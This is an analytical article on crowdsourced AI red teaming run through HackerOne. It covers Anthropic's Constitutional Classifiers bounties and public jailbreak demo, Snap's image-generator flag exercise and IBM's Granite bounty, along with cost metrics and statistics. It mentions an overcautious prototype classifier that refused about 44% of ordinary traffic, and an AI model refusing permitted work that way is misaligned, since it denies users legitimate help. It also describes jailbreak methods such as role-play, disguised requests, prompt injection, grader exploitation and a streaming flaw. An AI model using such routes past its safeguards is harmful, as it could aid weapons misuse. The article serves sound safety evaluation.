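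Retesting is subject to the same randomness as triage. If the original prompt worked one time in ten, one polite answer after the fix gives the shop very little evidence that the fix worked. Thirty polite answers in a row would be fairly good evidence that this prompt works less often, but no evidence about other prompts.

Sprague argues, partly from HackerOne's own data, that companies now struggle more to fix flaws than to find them. She wrote in July 2026 that HackerOne's customers had cut the time to fix critical flaws by roughly 70% over the previous year, but the backlog of unfixed ones grew because discovery sped up even more. She says the delays come from confirming that a flaw is real, judging what it threatens, sending it to the right team and deciding what to fix first, rather than from the repair itself.

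The two trends can coexist. A company that used to receive and fix 10 critical flaws a month might now fix 15 but receive 20, so its backlog grows by five a month. The 70% could also make things look better than they are if it counts only fixed flaws, because that would leave out the hard ones still waiting.

Sprague's figures cover HackerOne's customers in general and may not apply to AI safety flaws. When a fix requires retraining a model, the repair itself can be the slow part. She also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since HackerOne is investing in tools to validate and fix flaws faster.

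### Return on Mitigation

Sprague proposes a way to put a dollar value on this work. In *A Call for a New Cybersecurity Measurement Standard*, she argues that return on investment suits security badly, because security prevents losses and seldom brings in revenue. Her alternative, Return on Mitigation, replaces revenue with "mitigated loss," the damage a company avoided by fixing its flaws. Pearson and Russchen, in *Calculate Return on Mitigation (RoM) With Hai*, give the formula:

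Return on Mitigation = (mitigated losses − cost) ÷ cost × 100

The cost includes HackerOne's fees, the rewards and the customer's own work on fixes. The mitigated losses are much harder to know because they never happened. *Turning Risk Reduction into a Living Metric*, by Bozdemir, Collins and Love, explains that HackerOne estimates them from how likely an attacker was to exploit each flaw and how much one incident would have cost.

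Suppose the shop spends $100,000 and fixes ten serious flaws, each of which could have cost it $200,000. If each flaw had a 10% chance of being exploited, the mitigated losses are $200,000 and the return is 100%. If the chance was 2%, the same testing gives mitigated losses of $40,000 and a return of −60%.

HackerOne's *Calculating Cybersecurity ROI with Return on Mitigation (RoM)* gives a real example from a financial company, covering bug bounty and related work from 2021 to 2023. HackerOne credits the company with avoiding $14.9 million in losses by fixing 102 critical flaws, or $146,400 each. It values each of the company's 257 high-severity flaws at $34,160. These values are 3% and 0.7% of $4.88 million, IBM's 2024 figure for the average cost of a data breach, so HackerOne probably multiplied that figure by an assumed chance of exploitation for each type of flaw. With a 1% chance for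 critical flaws, the $14.9 million would fall to about $5 million.

Customers can replace the default likelihoods and costs with their own, and HackerOne's *Crowdsourced Security ROI (RoM)* acknowledges that the result is only as accurate as the estimates used. The measure also gives the program full credit for every flaw, although the customer's own staff might have found some before an attacker did.

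It suits AI safety flaws least well. The shop can at least start from the average cost of a data breach when estimating the loss from a chatbot that leaks customers' addresses, but it would have to guess both the likelihood and the cost of the chatbot insulting a customer's religion.

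## What the Anthropic, Snap and IBM engagements show

HackerOne says it has tested more than 1,700 AI assets for its customers. Most of the results are private, so outsiders have to judge the service by the few customers that have publicly discussed their work with HackerOne. Anthropic has published detailed results, including its failures. Snap has shared a few numbers, and IBM has announced a program.

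### Anthropic's private bounty

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from using its model, Claude, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are separate AI models that check what users write and what Claude answers, and block anything dangerous. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules that allow, for instance, a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

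Anthropic tested a prototype in a private bug bounty run with HackerOne. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively participated. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions Claude answered. Participants spent roughly 4,720 hours by one estimate, though Anthropic usually says "over 3,000."

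Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, although nine showed it answering more than six. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 per hour of testing. That is cheap for skilled work because bounties don't pay for unsuccessful hours.

The prototype's big advantage, however, was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too cautious for Anthropic to release. Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading system, for example with very long answers that scored well but contained little useful information.

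One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak but exposed a mistake in how Anthropic had set up the system. Claude could keep writing for up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after a classifier had flagged its answer. The testers had come to attack the classifiers and found a flaw in the software around them, which is a good example of what Sprague wants outsiders to do.

### The public demo

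From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers trained to block questions about chemical weapons. The demo had eight levels, with one question each. On the third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post covering both tests, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. The most successful attacks disguised the requests, used role-play or injected prompts. One entrant, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. The four entrants shared $55,000.

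The classifiers did slow them down. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50.

In November 2026, HackerOne's product page still carried a quotation, attributed to Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, saying that the challenge had produced over 300,000 interactions, 3,700 hours of red teaming and "zero universal jailbreaks." The first two figures are from the demo, but the demo produced one universal jailbreak, as Anthropic's post and HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* both report. Perhaps somebody combined the private bounty's result with the demo's figures.

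Sprague's 2025 account also includes a claim that the public record doesn't support. She wrote that the challenge "surfaced high-impact issues in reinforcement learning environments," the settings in which a model learns by trial and error, but Anthropic's report on the demo doesn't mention any such issues. She may know of findings that Anthropic never published.

She also wrote that when Anthropic wanted to test its defenses, "they didn't turn inward." But Anthropic tested them internally as well as through HackerOne. Sharma and colleagues mention internal red teaming of prototypes, and Anthropic ran an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic also thanked three other outside groups, Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AISI, for attacking other prototypes.

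### What it means when 183 testers find nothing

The demo may seem to contradict the private bounty, but the two results fit together fairly well.

Suppose every tester has the same small chance, p, of finding a universal jailbreak. The probability that all 183 testers fail is (1 − p)^183, which falls to 5% when p is about 1.6%. (Dividing three by the number of testers gives about the same figure.) So at 95% confidence, the private bounty's result is compatible with any success rate up to about 1.6% per tester.

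In the demo, one of 339 entrants (about 0.3%) found a universal jailbreak. If the rate had been the same in the private bounty, there would have been a 58% chance that none of its 183 testers found one, so one success in the larger group is not surprising.

Most HackerOne engagements are much smaller. If 20 testers find no universal jailbreak, the success rate could still be as high as 14% per tester. At the demo's rate, a company would need about 1,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

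The two tests are only roughly comparable because they used different classifiers and questions. The demo's automatic grading also made it easier to improve an attack than in the private test, where testers usually got one retry after feedback. Neither group was a random sample. Anthropic picked the private testers partly for their experience, while anyone could try the demo.

The two headcounts also leave out different people. Anthropic counted someone among the 183 only if they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The 339 are the people who passed at least one level of the demo, out of 13,960 who tried it. Counting all 13,960 would cut the demo's success rate to about 0.007%.

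One person can publish a jailbreak for everyone else to use, so the risk from dangerous weapons depends on more than the rate per tester. Anthropic's safeguards report treats this as the most important threat. In May 2025, the company expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than about 10 to 20% of days.

### Anthropic's later bounties

Anthropic launched another private bounty with HackerOne in May 2025 to test the classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The program closed that month, and its participants moved on to a new one for Claude Opus 4.

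The announcement gives no results, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably reports them. It describes bounties, supported by HackerOne, for four systems, the first of which protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

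| System tested | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4, new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4, cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The testers estimated that the four jailbreaks in the top row took an average of 27 hours each to find. These jailbreaks are the best evidence for Sprague's advice from any of these engagements, because outsiders broke a defense that Anthropic had already tested extensively, and Anthropic then built a stronger one.

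The bottom row shows only one high-risk jailbreak, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together are stronger evidence of improvement, with eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design.

Bounty participants found no jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but expert testers outside the program found one, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues don't say who these experts were.

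Government testers had similar successes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic had given them unprotected models, internal documents and the classifiers' live scores, so their results can't be fairly compared with the crowd's. Anthropic believes that bounties bring in many varied reports, while specialists find subtler attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

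In 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. The launch announcement includes no findings.

### Snap's image generator

Snap hired HackerOne before launching its first text-to-image product. The underlying models already had safeguards, but Snap wanted extra testing because of who uses Snapchat. Its safety team chose eight categories of harmful images, such as violence and self-harm. The team also wrote detailed descriptions of images to use as flags, each with its own bounty.

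HackerOne reports that 21 researchers took part. The first exercise had over 100 flags, and Snap removed each one after somebody captured it. The second had ten, which were much harder and paid more. Only four of the 21 researchers captured any of them.

This is decent evidence for using a fairly large group. If Snap had picked five of the 21 at random, there would have been a 30% chance of missing all four successful researchers. With ten, the chance falls to about 6%. Snap would also have had trouble picking the right people in advance. Ilana Arbisser, who leads Snap's technical work on AI safety, was surprised that many researchers who knew little about AI got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

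But HackerOne doesn't say how many of the ten flags the four researchers captured, or whether Snap's own staff had tried the same flags. Sprague says Snap also had its AI tested for security flaws, though HackerOne's case study gives no results for that work.

Arbisser expects Snap to rely more on automation and existing datasets as these kinds of harm become familiar, with people still crucial in new areas. Snap's exercise helped automate part of the researchers' work, because their prompts went into the dataset Snap uses to check its models.

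She also said in HackerOne's *Celebrating 10 Years of Partnership* that Snap uses red teaming to learn what is possible, not necessarily what is likely. A captured flag shows that the product can make a particular image, but not how often an ordinary user would see one like it. Arbisser thinks AI agents are more useful for measuring that, because they can repeat an attack many times with small changes. She said human ingenuity worked better than AI-written attacks or standard sets of prompts, but gave no figures.

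### IBM's Granite models

IBM's bounty for Granite, its family of openly available AI models, offers up to $100,000 in total rewards, according to IBM Research's *IBM further strengthens Granite for enterprise deployment with HackerOne*. Researchers attack the models while Granite Guardian, a separate safety filter, is switched on. IBM sees little use in learning about attacks that Guardian already stops, and plans to use the successful ones to create training data for Granite.

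IBM's and HackerOne's announcements give no results, so the program shows only that IBM was willing to pay for this kind of testing. IBM says that with Guardian on, jailbreaks succeed 0.03% of the time on HarmBench, a standard red teaming test. A bounty would be a good way to check that number, because people, unlike a fixed test, can adapt their attacks to Guardian. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about their own system, warning that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may build defenses that fit those tests too closely.

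Leaving Guardian on during the test makes sense for a bank that plans to use Granite with the filter. The test reveals less about deliberate misuse, because anyone can download Granite and run it without Guardian.

### Whether the crowd did better than employees would have

None of the three companies reports giving an internal team the same task and budget as HackerOne's researchers. Anthropic comes closest to such a comparison, since it used internal teams, automated attacks, bounties and outside specialists on related systems. But the systems, questions and levels of access kept changing, so the methods can't be ranked from its results.

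The bounty's participants found four universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the published results don't show how many Anthropic's own employees would have found. Ten employees given the same eight questions, the same access and the same total hours might have found two of the four, in which case the crowd's advantage would be the other two, or they might have found all four, in which case the bounty would have been unnecessary.

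Anthropic's experience is stronger evidence for having outsiders test AI systems than for using a crowd. The government specialists at AISI and CAISI are also outsiders, and they found several universal jailbreaks, though their extra access helped. A company that can get a small team of such specialists might do better with them than with 200 bounty hunters. Most companies can't, and for them a bounty may be the best outside testing they can buy.

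### What companies choose to publish

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed six early red teaming exercises on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They argued that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk verges on "security theater," meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They found no standard for what companies should disclose. Only half of the exercises led to public examples of the harmful behavior testers found, and none led a company to cancel a release.

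Feffer and colleagues also found that crowds with little time tended to stick to harms that were easy to produce. The HackerOne engagements handled this fairly well by giving testers a reason to move on to harder problems. Anthropic paid more for jailbreaks that answered more questions, and Snap removed flags once researchers had captured them. Feffer and colleagues still saw value in red teaming, which in all six exercises revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

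The lack of reporting standards is harder to fix. Suppose ten companies hire HackerOne, and only the three with flattering results agree to a case study. Readers would see three successes out of three, even if every published number was accurate. There is no evidence that HackerOne's customers do this, but a company whose chatbot did badly has an obvious reason to keep quiet. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls for guidelines on sharing red teaming results openly and responsibly. Guidelines would help most if companies had to commit, before they knew the results, to publishing basic numbers.

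HackerOne does favor some sharing. It says other social media companies can test their own products with Snap's flags, although its case study publishes only one of them. Developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a cyber jailbreak is, so Anthropic has proposed a five-level severity scale. With a common scale, a company could at least report that testers had found two critical jailbreaks without revealing how they worked.

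Anthropic, HackerOne's most prominent AI red teaming customer, is also one of its suppliers. Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* explains that Claude powers HackerOne's agent Hai. Each company therefore has a commercial reason to praise the other, and each features the other's executives in its marketing. Anthropic's technical papers deserve much more weight than these endorsements, because the papers describe the jailbreaks that worked and the ones the bounties missed.
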